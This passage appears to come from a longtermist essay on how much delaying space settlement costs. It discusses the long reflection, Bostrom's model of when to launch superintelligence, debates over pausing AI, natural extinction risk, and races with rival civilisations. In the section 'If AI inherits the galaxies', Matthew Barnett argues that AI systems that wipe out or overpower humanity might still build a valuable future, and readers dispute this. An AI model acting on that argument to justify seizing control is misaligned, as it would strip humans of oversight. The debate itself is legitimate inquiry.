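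Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, concludes that Bostrom's reasoning supports protecting humanity's long-term potential in general, but does not show that reducing existential risk is the best way to do it. Beckstead also argues that a civilisation could waste its potential through a lower quality of life as well as a smaller population. On this view, a civilisation might have reason to delay expansion even if its survival were already secure.

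### A long reflection before settlement

MacAskill has proposed that before humanity settles space, it should make itself safe and then spend a very long time working out what is worth doing, a period he calls the long reflection. He argues that people in the past confidently held moral beliefs that now seem appalling, and that people today probably hold beliefs that will seem appalling later. Aristotle, for example, was brilliant and took morality seriously, yet he defended slavery. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), a civilisation that expanded to the stars too soon might take its errors with it.

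Ord suggests a long reflection of centuries or more. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA 2020) collects other suggestions, including "perhaps tens of thousands of years" from the Global Priorities Institute, and both 10,000 years and a million years from MacAskill. A 10,000-year delay loses one part in 550,000 of the reachable galaxies, and a million-year delay loses one part in 5,500. Even the million-year delay would therefore be worth the loss if it made the future 0.02% better.

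MacAskill compares the reflection to thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. The comparison is about right, since a career lasts about 80,000 hours and one part in 550,000 of that is about nine minutes. For a million-year reflection, the equivalent is about 15 hours.

In *The Precipice*, Ord makes the long reflection the second of three phases. Humanity first reaches what he calls existential security, where the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. It then reflects, and only afterwards sets out to achieve its potential. Ord thinks people need enough confidence in the broad direction before each step they might be unable to reverse, but they don't have to answer every moral question first.

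Settling distant galaxies is hard to reverse. A message sent a million years after the ships would still reach all but one in 5,500 of the galaxies within range, but the settlers could ignore it, and those more than halfway to the edge of that range could never send a reply that reached home. Ord also notes that settlements need to be heading in a good direction before expansion cuts them off from one another.

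MacAskill considers dividing the universe among the people alive now and letting them trade. He guesses this might give each of ten billion people a thousand galaxies, though by Ord's count each would get about two. He worries that if there is a correct answer about what is valuable, many of the owners would not find it. He hopes well-informed people with enough time would converge on one answer. If they did not, they could compromise and devote different regions to different ideals.

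Waiting loses so small a share of the galaxies that a long reflection is justified, but how long it should last depends on how quickly it produces results. Suppose that a civilisation leaving today would fall 10% short of the best it could do, and that every thousand years of reflection halves the shortfall. It should stop reflecting when another year would improve the future by less than one part in 5.5 billion, the share of galaxies lost with each year of delay. This happens after about 18,500 years, by which time the delay has lost one part in 300,000 of the galaxies.

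Robin Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, doubts that people could sustain such a pause or end it. Many small choices add up within decades to changes that would be impractical to undo. Preventing those changes for centuries would take far more intrusive global control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. People would also get used to a static world and come to prefer it. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

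A pause that never ended would be an existential catastrophe, because it would permanently close off most of what humanity could do. If a million-year reflection had even a 1 in 5,500 chance of becoming permanent, the expected loss from that chance would equal the loss of all the galaxies that became unreachable in the meantime. For a 10,000-year reflection, a chance of 1 in 550,000 would be enough. So if Hanson is even slightly right, the greatest expected loss from a long reflection comes from the chance that it never ends, rather than from the expansion of space.

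Hanson's objection is strongest against a plan to stop all irreversible change. He accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and postponing only settlement would be closer to that. Ord also hopes to avoid a single world government. He favours the fewest binding international rules that would stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

MacAskill has since developed the idea of "viatopia", which may be easier to put into practice. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* describes this as a state from which society can steer itself towards a good future without first settling what that future is. *Why viatopia is important* explains how people might reach it by delaying major decisions one step at a time, for example by extending a global constitutional convention whenever they found another question that needed thought.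 Nobody would have to commit in advance to 10,000 years, though Hanson's worry about a pause that keeps being extended would still apply.

The reflection may also not happen in the futures that most need it. Lukas Gloor, in an essay that MichaelA quotes, argues that careful and well-meaning people would avoid most bad outcomes anyway. He expects most future suffering to come from events passing a point of no return before such people are in control. If he is right, the promise of later reflection is a weak reason to neglect those dangers now.

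### Does a delay make anyone safer?

The break-even formula shows how much safety a delay has to provide, but doesn't show whether any particular delay provides it. Ord claims only that waiting is worthwhile if going more slowly would reduce the risk.

Postponing departure has no direct effect on most of the dangers that a civilisation faces at home. If people delayed launching ships by a decade but kept developing dangerous weapons at the same pace, they would have the same weapons on the same date. To become safer, they would have to slow the dangerous work itself or use the extra time to build safeguards. A treaty or a better-run laboratory may reduce the risk without delaying the launch, in which case the added safety does not require giving up any of the reachable universe.

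Even research meant to improve safety can add danger. David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, gives the example of technology for deflecting asteroids, which could protect the Earth from an impact but which people could also use to steer an asteroid towards it. Ord and others who worry about existential risk advise against developing it, because they think misuse is more likely than the natural disaster it would prevent.

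Because a delay loses so few galaxies, the case for waiting depends almost entirely on whether it raises or lowers the risk. A ten-year delay that reduced the chance of survival from 90% to 89.9% would be clearly wrong, and one that raised it from 89.9% to 90% would be just as clearly right. The lost galaxies would hardly matter in either case. So knowing that the loss is small doesn't help someone who cannot tell which way the risk will move.

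However, moderate confidence that a delay improves the odds of survival is enough to justify it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a ten-year delay raises those odds by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance that it lowers them by the same amount. The expected gain is 0.02 percentage points, about 120,000 times what is needed to make up for the lost galaxies. If the chances were equal, the expected gain would be zero and the delay would cause a small net loss.

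### When later centuries are dangerous too

Many who argue for caution believe existential risk is high. Ord puts it at one in six over the century to 2100. Thorstad argues that this belief can weaken their case, because if later centuries are just as dangerous, surviving this one gains little.

He begins with a simple model, which he credits to Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value v, and in each century there is the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

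v × (1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries like the present one if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. Whatever the level of risk, reducing this century's risk by a fraction f adds f × v, where v is the value of one century, so even removing the risk completely adds no more than v. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good than reducing this century's risk by one trillionth of its level.

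Growth in value makes survival more important, but high risk still limits the total value that can be expected. If value per century grows with the cube of time, as it might for a civilisation spreading in all directions, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 60 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20% per century. When the risk is 0.02% per century, the same proportional cut is worth 75 billion times that value. Thorstad adds that the civilisation would have to start spreading soon for the growth to help much.

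The future can still be very valuable if risk is high now but soon falls. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. The table gives his results, in centuries like the present, for reducing this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
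| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly not survive it, so later safety is worth almost nothing in advance.

Thorstad's objection changes the share lost to delay in the break-even formula, but not the relative gain. Raising the chance of getting through this century from 80% to 82% increases the expected value of everything afterwards by 2.5%, whether that future is short or long. But at a steady risk of 20% per century, a civilisation lasts only about 450 more years on average. If settling space would bring a better but equally risky era, starting that era a year late would lose about one part in 450 of its expected value. A relative gain of one part in a thousand would then make up for about five months of delay, instead of 5.5 million years.

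The case for very long delays therefore depends on risk becoming extremely low. *What is existential security* points out that even a very small yearly risk makes catastrophe almost certain if it lasts long enough. To have an even chance of surviving the 100 billion years it takes to get to 99% of the reachable galaxies, a civilisation would need an average yearly risk below about 1 in 140 billion.

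Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting the risk to fall and finds none of them convincing:

- **People may become wiser.** He finds this too vague. Uniting the world under one government, for instance, would make leaders care about more people, but several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population. The number of people their leaders care about could grow at most twentyfold, which he thinks is far too little.
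- **Richer societies may spend more on safety.** The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner models a society in which extra consumption matters less as people get richer, while they have more to lose. Under some conditions, the best policy drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model blames consumption for the danger, although the worst risks come from new technology, and that real governments may not choose the best policy.
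- **Settling other planets may protect against disasters.** This works well against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 per century. An engineered disease could travel between nearby planets. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but Thorstad thinks they are millennia away.

The case for caution is stronger for the next few centuries than for the distant future. Ord argues that a civilisation with independent settlements in many galaxies would be much harder to destroy, and that a disaster could no longer spread between them once the expansion of the universe had cut them off from one another. If a thousand settlements each had an independent 1% chance of dying out, the chance of losing them all would be 1 in 10^2000. A flaw they all inherited from home could still destroy them separately, which is another reason to look for such flaws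 before leaving.

Even a small chance of lasting safety is also enough to make survival extremely valuable on average. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to one in a billion per century after two centuries. By Thorstad's formula, that possibility alone would make reducing this century's risk from 20% to 18% worth about 160,000 times as much as the present century. To reject this conclusion, someone would have to be almost certain that such safety is impossible, or refuse to base decisions on small chances of enormous value.

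## Why a small share may still be too much

The break-even formula doesn't include the number of galaxies. Leaving now and waiting both offer a chance at the same future, so the size of that future cancels out. The size does matter when the benefit of waiting doesn't depend on how many galaxies are within reach. People then have to count the loss in galaxies, stars or lives. Those alive today may face such a choice, because a delay could postpone medicine that would have saved them.

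### Shares and absolute amounts

In the earlier example, a ten-year wait raises the chance of survival from 90% to 90.1%. With 17.5 billion galaxies in reach, the better odds add 17.5 million to the number the civilisation can expect to settle, and the delay removes about 29. If only 17.5 million galaxies were in reach, the gain would be 17,500 and the loss 0.029. The gain is about 600,000 times the loss in both cases, so the decision doesn't depend on how many galaxies are in reach.

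Suppose a civilisation could save a million lives by spending a year building hospitals instead of ships, and that leaving a year later would not affect its chance of survival. If its future would otherwise hold 10^15 lives, the delay would lose one part in 5.5 billion of them, or about 180,000, so the hospitals are the better choice. But the same share is about 2 × 10^34 lives if its future would hold 10^44, a rough figure for biological humans living around all the reachable stars until the stars go out. In that case, building the ships is far better.

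For anyone who counts every possible life equally, three galaxies a year is a huge loss. Even a second's delay puts at least 6,000 stars out of reach, enough to support 60 trillion people at ten billion per star. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that few charitable causes could do as much good as bringing settlement forward by one second. He still put safety first, because the benefit of greater safety also grows with the size of the future.

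In practice, the hospitals would probably affect survival too, and someone who counts every possible life would have to judge them mainly by that effect.

### What people alive today stand to lose

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Bostrom considers a version in which people's main obligations are to those who exist now or will come to exist. Extinction is then bad because it cuts lives short, and the loss of people who would never be born does not count. Hardly anyone in later generations counts in the choice between speed and safety, also because large decisions change who meets whom and which children they have. Each option therefore leads to a different set of future people, few of whom would be better off under one option than under another.

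If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them on average, and about six billion people were alive when Bostrom wrote. He considers this loss a very large disaster, but roughly comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian would then treat existential risk as one important cause among several.

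The calculation changes if some people alive today might live far longer. Bostrom mentions that this could happen through a breakthrough that halts ageing or a sudden acceleration of technology. Technological forecasts have such a poor record that he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1%. These people might then have billions of years of subjective life. How much they would gain is uncertain, because extra resources usually add little to the wellbeing of someone who already has plenty. Bostrom points out that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means. But he sees no clear reason why longer lives and greater mental powers should lose their value in the same way.

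Existing people benefit from all this only if they are still alive when it happens. Bostrom therefore argues that a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk that people die in a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age while waiting, and cannot always put safety first.

### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom (2026) models this trade-off mathematically in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses human abilities, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the broadly capable AI that would lead to it. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease, but it might also kill everyone.

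The simplest model has two options: launch now or never. Without superintelligence, people have 40 more years to live on average. With it, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. At these limits, the gamble no longer raises average life expectancy. They don't account for other reasons to refuse it, such as aversion to risk.

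People may also be able to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom assumes the risk falls by a constant percentage of its current level each year. The table gives some of the launch dates that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds best for people who care only about how long they live.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 99% |
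|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | At once | At once | At once | At once | 58 years |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The case for an early launch is stronger when progress is very slow, because waiting adds little safety, or very fast, because the work is soon done. Delays are longest when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but useful.

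It pays to wait as long as the yearly fall in risk outweighs the deaths that happen in the meantime. In this model, that stops being true when the remaining risk reaches

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and k is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, k is about 0.105. With Bostrom's death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. Starting from 20%, that takes eight months.

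The result depends heavily on the figure of 1 in 40. Bostrom gets it from a 40-year life expectancy by treating people of every age as equally likely to die. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. With the actual rate, the formula gives a launch risk of about 6% and a wait of 11 years, or about ten after allowing for the ageing of people who are alive now. Bostrom does not make this calculation. His general conclusion still holds, since ten years is a short delay, but the longer wait weakens the case for launching almost at once.

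The formula also shows why people of different ages would disagree about when to launch. Someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should accept a launch risk of up to 48% when the risk is falling by 10% a year. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so waiting does not yet reduce that person's life expectancy. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the healthy and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore tends to shorten the best delay.

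### Pauses, side effects and criticism of the model

Other refinements can lengthen or shorten the best delay. If people value later years less, they should wait longer, unless life after the launch would be much better than life now. If they also dislike gambling with the years they already have, the best delay grows a little more. Even with all these effects included, and a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, people should launch while the chance that everyone will die is still about one in five.

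Bostrom thinks safety research will speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, before progress slows. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. In several scenarios, people do best to reach AGI sooner than they otherwise would and pause once it exists.

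He also warns that a badly run pause could do harm. Work might move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, making progress more explosive when it ended. A temporary ban might become permanent.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* covers only the interests of existing people, and Bostrom leaves those of future generations for later work. On the forum LessWrong, one reader predicted that people would quote the paper's slogans in favour of faster AI and forget how much the calculation leaves out. A commenter who appears to be Bostrom replied that he does not, all things considered, hold the view that only existing people's interests matter. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible position that combines several moral views.

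The model has gaps even as an account of what is good for living people. As another reader pointed out, Bostrom accepts that anti-ageing medicine developed without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait, but he never estimates how likely such medicine is. If it cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, the best pause in the scenario above, with a starting risk of 80%, would rise from 6 years to 18, or to 34 if people discounted later years less heavily.

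In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom describes the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he turns 65. Like Bostrom, he is thinking about people who already exist, but he is far more worried about the launch.

Readers also disagreed about whether a delay harms people or only fails to help them. One supporter of faster AI argued that a government that blocks medical research is responsible for the resulting deaths, just as someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head is responsible for the patient's death. An opponent replied that the disease is responsible, and that nobody has a right to discoveries scientists haven't made yet. Many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If they see a delay as a failure to help, they may give the lost years less weight than Bostrom's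 model does.

### Barnett on the ten-million-year pause

The argument from astronomical numbers also comes up in debates about pausing AI. In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, Eevee (2024) asked for objections to a group that campaigns to halt AI development. Matthew Barnett, who expects AI's effects to be overwhelmingly positive, answered that he would not support a five-year delay that reduced existential risk by only 0.001 percentage points, but would seriously consider one that reduced it by ten points.

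Even the smaller reduction in risk is worth about 11,000 times as many galaxies as a five-year delay loses. But the delay looks very bad for people alive now. The reduction would save about 80,000 of them on average, while around 310 million people would die during the five years, and earlier AI might have saved many of those.

One participant replied that the answer depends on population ethics, because a catastrophe would affect vastly more potential people than a delay would. Another quoted Bostrom's estimate that one percentage point of safety is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Barnett asked how many people literally believed this and would accept such a pause if it were feasible. He suspected from the votes against his comments that a fair number would.

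Two other participants expected a five-year delay to reduce the risk by about ten percentage points or more. If they are right, the case for a pause doesn't depend on accepting Bostrom's figure. Barnett called this a reasonable disagreement. But he rejects the argument that existential risk outweighs everything else by so many orders of magnitude that even a policy with a tiny effect on it deserves support. He compares this argument to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger gets someone's money by promising an immense reward, even though the promise is almost certainly false.

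Bostrom's arithmetic can be right even though most people are reluctant to wait ten million years. At today's population, about 8 × 10^14 people would live and die during the pause, vastly fewer than 1% of 10^44 future lives. The reluctance makes sense for anyone who gives extra weight to people who already exist, or who doubts that a pause would bring the promised safety.

### How far ahead forecasts can count

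Barnett also argues that predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach, so distant benefits should count for less. He suggests a small discount rate as a practical way to allow for this.

Critics replied that even a small constant rate makes the distant future count for almost nothing. With such a rate, they argued, prehistoric people could have justified giving up all of present civilisation for a slightly better meal. Barnett agreed there is a decent case against a fixed rate, but he still thinks the world in a billion years is much harder to predict than the world in a thousand. He suspects his opponents expect humanity's values to become fixed at some point, which would make the future predictable from then on, and he finds this speculative. One participant suggested a rate that rises while technology is changing quickly and falls once progress slows, and one of the critics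 broadly agreed.

Barnett's objection weakens the case for extreme caution, but it is not a reason to hurry towards the outer shell. Travellers would need about 400 billion years to reach the galaxies that a year's delay puts out of range, so doubts about distant forecasts apply most strongly to those galaxies. Giving less weight to the far future mainly makes the interests of people alive now more important.

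### If AI inherits the galaxies

In a separate essay, Barnett questions whether a catastrophe caused by AI would leave the galaxies unsettled. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would do so, but AI systems that wiped out or overpowered humanity might still settle them and build a civilisation of great value. He argues that the usual case for delay rests on the unstated assumption that the human species matters more than other thinking beings. He accepts that someone could argue for delay on other grounds, such as that AI systems would lack consciousness or cause great suffering, but he rarely sees people make that case in detail.

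Several readers replied that AI systems would probably not share human values. Future generations of humans inherit genes and culture from people alive today, so their values are likely to be much closer to ours. Another reader thought an AI that seized power by force would be a worse heir than one people had chosen after long reflection. Others argued that nobody knows whether AI systems would be conscious, and that people should find out before an irreversible handover. Barnett answered that this uncertainty also means AI might have better values than humans, in which case a delay would risk entrenching worse ones.

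If a future run by AI would be worth 99% as much as one run by humans, a takeover would lose 1% of the total value. Reducing the chance of a takeover by one percentage point would then be worth one part in 10,000 of the future, which still makes up for a delay of about 550,000 years. If the AI-run future would be worth just as much, preventing a takeover would gain nothing, and if it would be worth more, preventing one would make things worse. Barnett's objection therefore succeeds only if AI would do about as well as humans or better.

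If nobody can estimate w, people could wait to learn more and lose very few galaxies. They could still hand over control later, but they probably could not take it back once they had. That favours delay if they would use the time to learn and be willing to act on what they found. Barnett's worry about entrenched human values is a reason to doubt that they would be willing to act.

He concludes that the clearest question is whether a delay is good for people alive today. In an exchange with one reader, he supposed that a ten-year pause would cut the risk from AI from 2% to 1%. If AI could have prevented 68 million deaths a year, the pause would lead to 680 million more deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population, to avoid a 1% chance of losing everyone. Even a two-year pause with the same benefit would lead to the deaths of 1.7% of the population.

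The reader agreed that a pause isn't worthwhile if future lives count for nothing and the pause reduces the risk by less than about one percentage point a year, but expected a notably larger reduction. On Barnett's figures, the threshold is 0.8 points a year, about 46 million times the reduction that someone who counted only galaxies would require. The calculation assumes that AI would prevent every death, including those from accidents and violence. If it could prevent only half of them, a reduction of 0.4 points a year would be enough.

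## When waiting is dangerous or others go first

A civilisation that is safe at home and has no competitors loses one part in 5.5 billion of the reachable universe to the expansion of space each year it waits. But a civilisation that waits on a single planet might go extinct before it leaves. It might also lose galaxies to people from Earth who left sooner, or to civilisations spreading from elsewhere. Any of these losses could be far larger than the loss to the expansion of space.

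### The yearly risk of dying out at home

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimate how high the risk from natural causes could be. They do not add up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and so on, because any such list might omit a danger that nobody has thought of. They start instead from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction is μ per year, the chance of lasting t years is

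e^(−μt)

At a yearly risk of about 1 in 14,000, a species would have only one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so a higher risk is almost impossible to believe. At 1 in 87,000, the chance of lasting that long is 10%, so the true risk is probably lower still. The genus *Homo* has existed for about two million years, which gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 by the same 10% standard.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test whether their limits are biased because only lucky species survive to calculate them. They suppose that a species must pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before it can study its own past. If that step happens by chance, the 1 in 14,000 limit rises by at most about 20%, and the 1 in 87,000 limit less than doubles. This is because when extinction rates are high, the few species that develop science do so unusually quickly, so they look back on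 a short history. The method fails only if science always takes almost exactly 200,000 years to appear. They find that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

Other evidence fits these limits. The highest cited estimate for mammals is about 1.8 extinctions per million species each year. Very large volcanic eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years by one estimate, but humans survived an enormous one 74,000 years ago.

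Ord estimates natural risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. A one-in-a-million chance of losing everything is an expected loss of a millionth of the future, 5,500 times the loss of the outer shell. The table makes the same comparison for other levels of risk, assuming that leaving on time would have avoided all of the risk.

| Avoidable risk per year | Where the figure comes from | Loss compared with the outer shell |
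|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | Near-certain limit on natural risk | 390,000 times |
| 1 in 87,000 | Likely limit, from *Homo sapiens* | 63,000 times |
| 1 in 870,000 | Likely limit, from the genus *Homo* | 6,300 times |
| 1 in 1 million | Ord's estimate of natural risk | 5,500 times |
| 1 in 30 million | Frequency of mass extinctions in the fossil record | 180 times |

These limits do not apply to dangers that people create, because our ancestors did not face such dangers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. By his estimate, if one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, or 1.8 million times the share of the reachable universe lost with each year of delay.

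Human extinction is hard to bring about. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone, in every kind of environment people live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. But a smaller disaster might keep people on Earth. A commenter on *Fruit picking as an existential risk* suggests that a single collapse could permanently prevent expansion to the stars, and each further collapse would use up more of the resources needed for recovery. The fossil record provides no evidence of how likely that is.

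### Which dangers an earlier departure avoids

Waiting a year adds only the risk that leaving a year earlier would have removed. If the yearly risk is three in a million at home and would still be two in a million after people had spread out, waiting a year adds a risk of one in a million.

The full risk of an asteroid impact counts as a reason to launch sooner, because the launch date doesn't affect when the asteroid hits, and settlements elsewhere would survive. The risk from a dangerous invention counts only if people could launch the ships before it appears without speeding up its development. A flaw that settlers carry with them hardly counts, because leaving sooner would not remove it.

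Much of the natural risk can also be avoided without travelling to other galaxies. A self-sufficient settlement at a nearby star would survive an asteroid or a volcanic winter on Earth, and a civilisation could build one promptly while still postponing its departure for other galaxies. A few natural dangers could reach nearby stars too. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list an estimate of one dangerous gamma-ray burst, an intense flash of radiation from a distant explosion, every 170 million years. If each burst wiped out a group of neighbouring settlements, the yearly risk would be about 32 times the yearly loss of the shell, but settlements on the far side of the Milky Way would avoid most of that risk.

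*How to end the time of perils* recommends sending life-carrying probes to other galaxies as early as possible. It estimates that 1.5 hours of the Sun's output could launch a one-ton probe to every galaxy cluster within reach, and that humanity could probably do this within 2,500 years. The probes would be a good defence against natural disasters, which are rare on such a timescale, but they would come too late for most of the dangers people might create in the next few centuries.

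For a civilisation that stays on one planet, natural risk alone sets a much shorter limit on waiting than the expansion of space does. If that risk is one in a million per year, the civilisation has a 1% chance of dying out during a 10,000-year wait and a 63% chance during a million-year wait. It has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving the ten-million-year delay that Bostrom thought a percentage point of safety would justify. The break-even formula allows for this, because q is the chance of surviving both the wait and whatever follows. But a very long wait will rarely raise q unless people first make their home much safer than it naturally is, or stop depending on a single home.

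### A pause that never ends

Any long pause, like the long reflection, might also become permanent. A one-in-a-million chance of that each year is as bad as an equal yearly risk of extinction, while getting stuck temporarily only lengthens the delay.

In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano writes that he would like people to be able to think slowly about what they want while AI systems protect them and compete for resources on their behalf. But he worries that this would remove a useful check, because communities whose thinking becomes badly dysfunctional now tend to lose out to others. If a community's resources were secure whatever it believed, it could keep making the same mistakes and then devote a large part of the universe to them.

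The loss depends on how many communities go wrong, and it is small if only a few do. In the comments, Christiano contrasts this with a more pessimistic view that nearly everyone would go wrong and only competition makes progress possible. He sees little evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread. History may not be much help here, though, because societies that stagnated in the past had neighbours who carried on, and in a worldwide pause there would be none.

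### When the first to arrive owns what it finds

Suppose two groups on Earth have equally fast ships, and one group leaves a year after the other. The early group reaches every galaxy first. If whoever arrives first owns the galaxy, the late group gets none, even though the delay doesn't reduce what humanity as a whole can reach, because the early group left on time.

In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) explains why such ownership might last. A group that can convert matter into energy could destroy its resources instead of surrendering them, so an invader would use a lot of resources and gain little. He also concludes that the group with more resources wins completely if it knows what its rival is doing, because it can send probes of the same mass to the same places and use its extra energy to make them slightly faster.

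A late start matters less when the journey is long. If ships travel a distance L, and waiting d years raises their speed from v₁ to v₂, the later ships arrive first when

L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

Ships that leave a year after others travelling at half the speed of light would have to be 13% faster to reach the nearest star first, but only one part in five million faster to reach Andromeda first. For a galaxy a billion light years away, one part in two billion is enough.

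Stuart Armstrong uses this advantage of speed in *To reduce astronomical waste* to argue that people should take their time and then go very fast. One commenter imagines one group leaving at 95% of light speed and a second leaving a million years later at 99%. The commenter's estimate that the second group would overtake the first after 40,000 light years is far too small. By Sandberg's rule, it would do so after about 24 million light years, and nearly all the reachable galaxies lie beyond that point.

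Other commenters reply that the first group would by then control all the space around the second, and might block the later probes or copy their design. Even friendly neighbours might rather accept a short delay to copy the technology than let someone else settle most of the universe. A group that expected this would launch early with poor ships and try to use others' research later. Sandberg similarly concludes that a weaker group has a reason to leave early and in secret, because the group with the most resources wins if everyone waits until technology can improve no further.

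People agree less about how much an early start within the solar system would matter. In the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one reader thinks that whoever first starts surrounding the Sun with solar collectors will probably gain a decisive advantage, unless AI has already decided the outcome. Another is unsure whether settling the solar system would add to the advantages a dominant power already has on Earth.

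Christiano discusses the same conflict with a reader of *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, who argues that if biological humans have to do the thinking, it might be quicker to start settling space at full speed than to wait for them to finish. Christiano replies that each year of delay would lose society only roughly a billionth of the value. This is about five times the loss from the expansion of space, which is close for a guess. He thinks speed matters at first mainly because people could claim nearby stars by reaching them before others, and he expects the world to abandon that rule before anyone sets out. His best guess, held with little confidence, is that people will quickly agree to protect those who want to take longer, some of whom might need years or decades to decide what they want.

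An agreement guaranteeing each group a share of the reachable galaxies would matter enormously to a slow group but would barely change the total for all groups combined. A tenth of those galaxies is about 1.75 billion. A group guaranteed that share would lose about a third of a galaxy by waiting a year to use it. If the first to arrive took everything, the same delay could lose the group all 1.75 billion.

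Without an agreement, each group has a reason to hurry even if all of them would prefer to wait. Humanity then loses because of the race itself. Groups may skip safety work, the group that thought least about what to do with the galaxies may win, and the racers may waste the resources they are competing for. Sandberg calculates that a group that burned half of its mass to launch the other half would reach 87% of light speed. Burning half of one galaxy would hardly matter, but racers who burned half of every galaxy they reached to stay ahead would lose as much as a civilisation that waited about four billion years.

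### Where two civilisations meet

Rivals from another planet start somewhere else, so a civilisation that leaves late still gets the galaxies nearest its home. Suppose that two civilisations are a comoving distance D apart and both leave now at the speed of light. Their spheres meet halfway, at a distance of D/2 from each home. If one of them leaves a year late, its sphere is always one light year smaller in radius than the other. The two radii still add up to D when the spheres meet, so the late civilisation reaches only

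(D − 1)/2

The year's delay has moved the border half a light year closer to its home.

If there are rivals at distance D on every side, the late civilisation's territory is roughly a sphere of radius D/2. A thin shell removes a share of 3ΔR/R from a sphere, and here ΔR is half a light year, so the share lost is

3 × ½ ÷ (D/2) = 3/D

If rivals are two billion light years away, a year's delay loses about 1 in 670 million of the galaxies within reach. This is about eight times the share lost to the expansion of space, but far fewer galaxies are lost because there are fewer to lose. At Ord's density, a sphere with a radius of one billion light years holds about 3.8 million galaxies, and delay loses about one of them every 180 years.

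The formula slightly understates the loss. Ord notes that when civilisations start at different times, the border is where their expanding regions meet, and it moves by more than half a light year away from the direct line between the two homes. In a cube-shaped territory, the total loss would be about 28% larger.

If the rivals started earlier, D should be the distance to their frontier on the day the waiting civilisation could have left, not to their home. At any common speed, the share lost per year of delay can also be written as 1.5/T, where T is the years until the spheres would meet. Slower ships move the border less for each year of delay, but they take longer to reach it.

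Rivals more than 33 billion light years away make no difference, because no galaxy is within reach of both civilisations. If the rivals are 16.5 billion light years away, delay loses the same share as it would with no rivals.

### How far away the rivals might be

Nobody has seen another civilisation, so any estimate of the distance to one has to come from a model. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known one. It describes "grabby" aliens, civilisations that all spread at the same speed, visibly change the space they occupy, prevent new civilisations like ours from arising there, and stop only when they meet one another.

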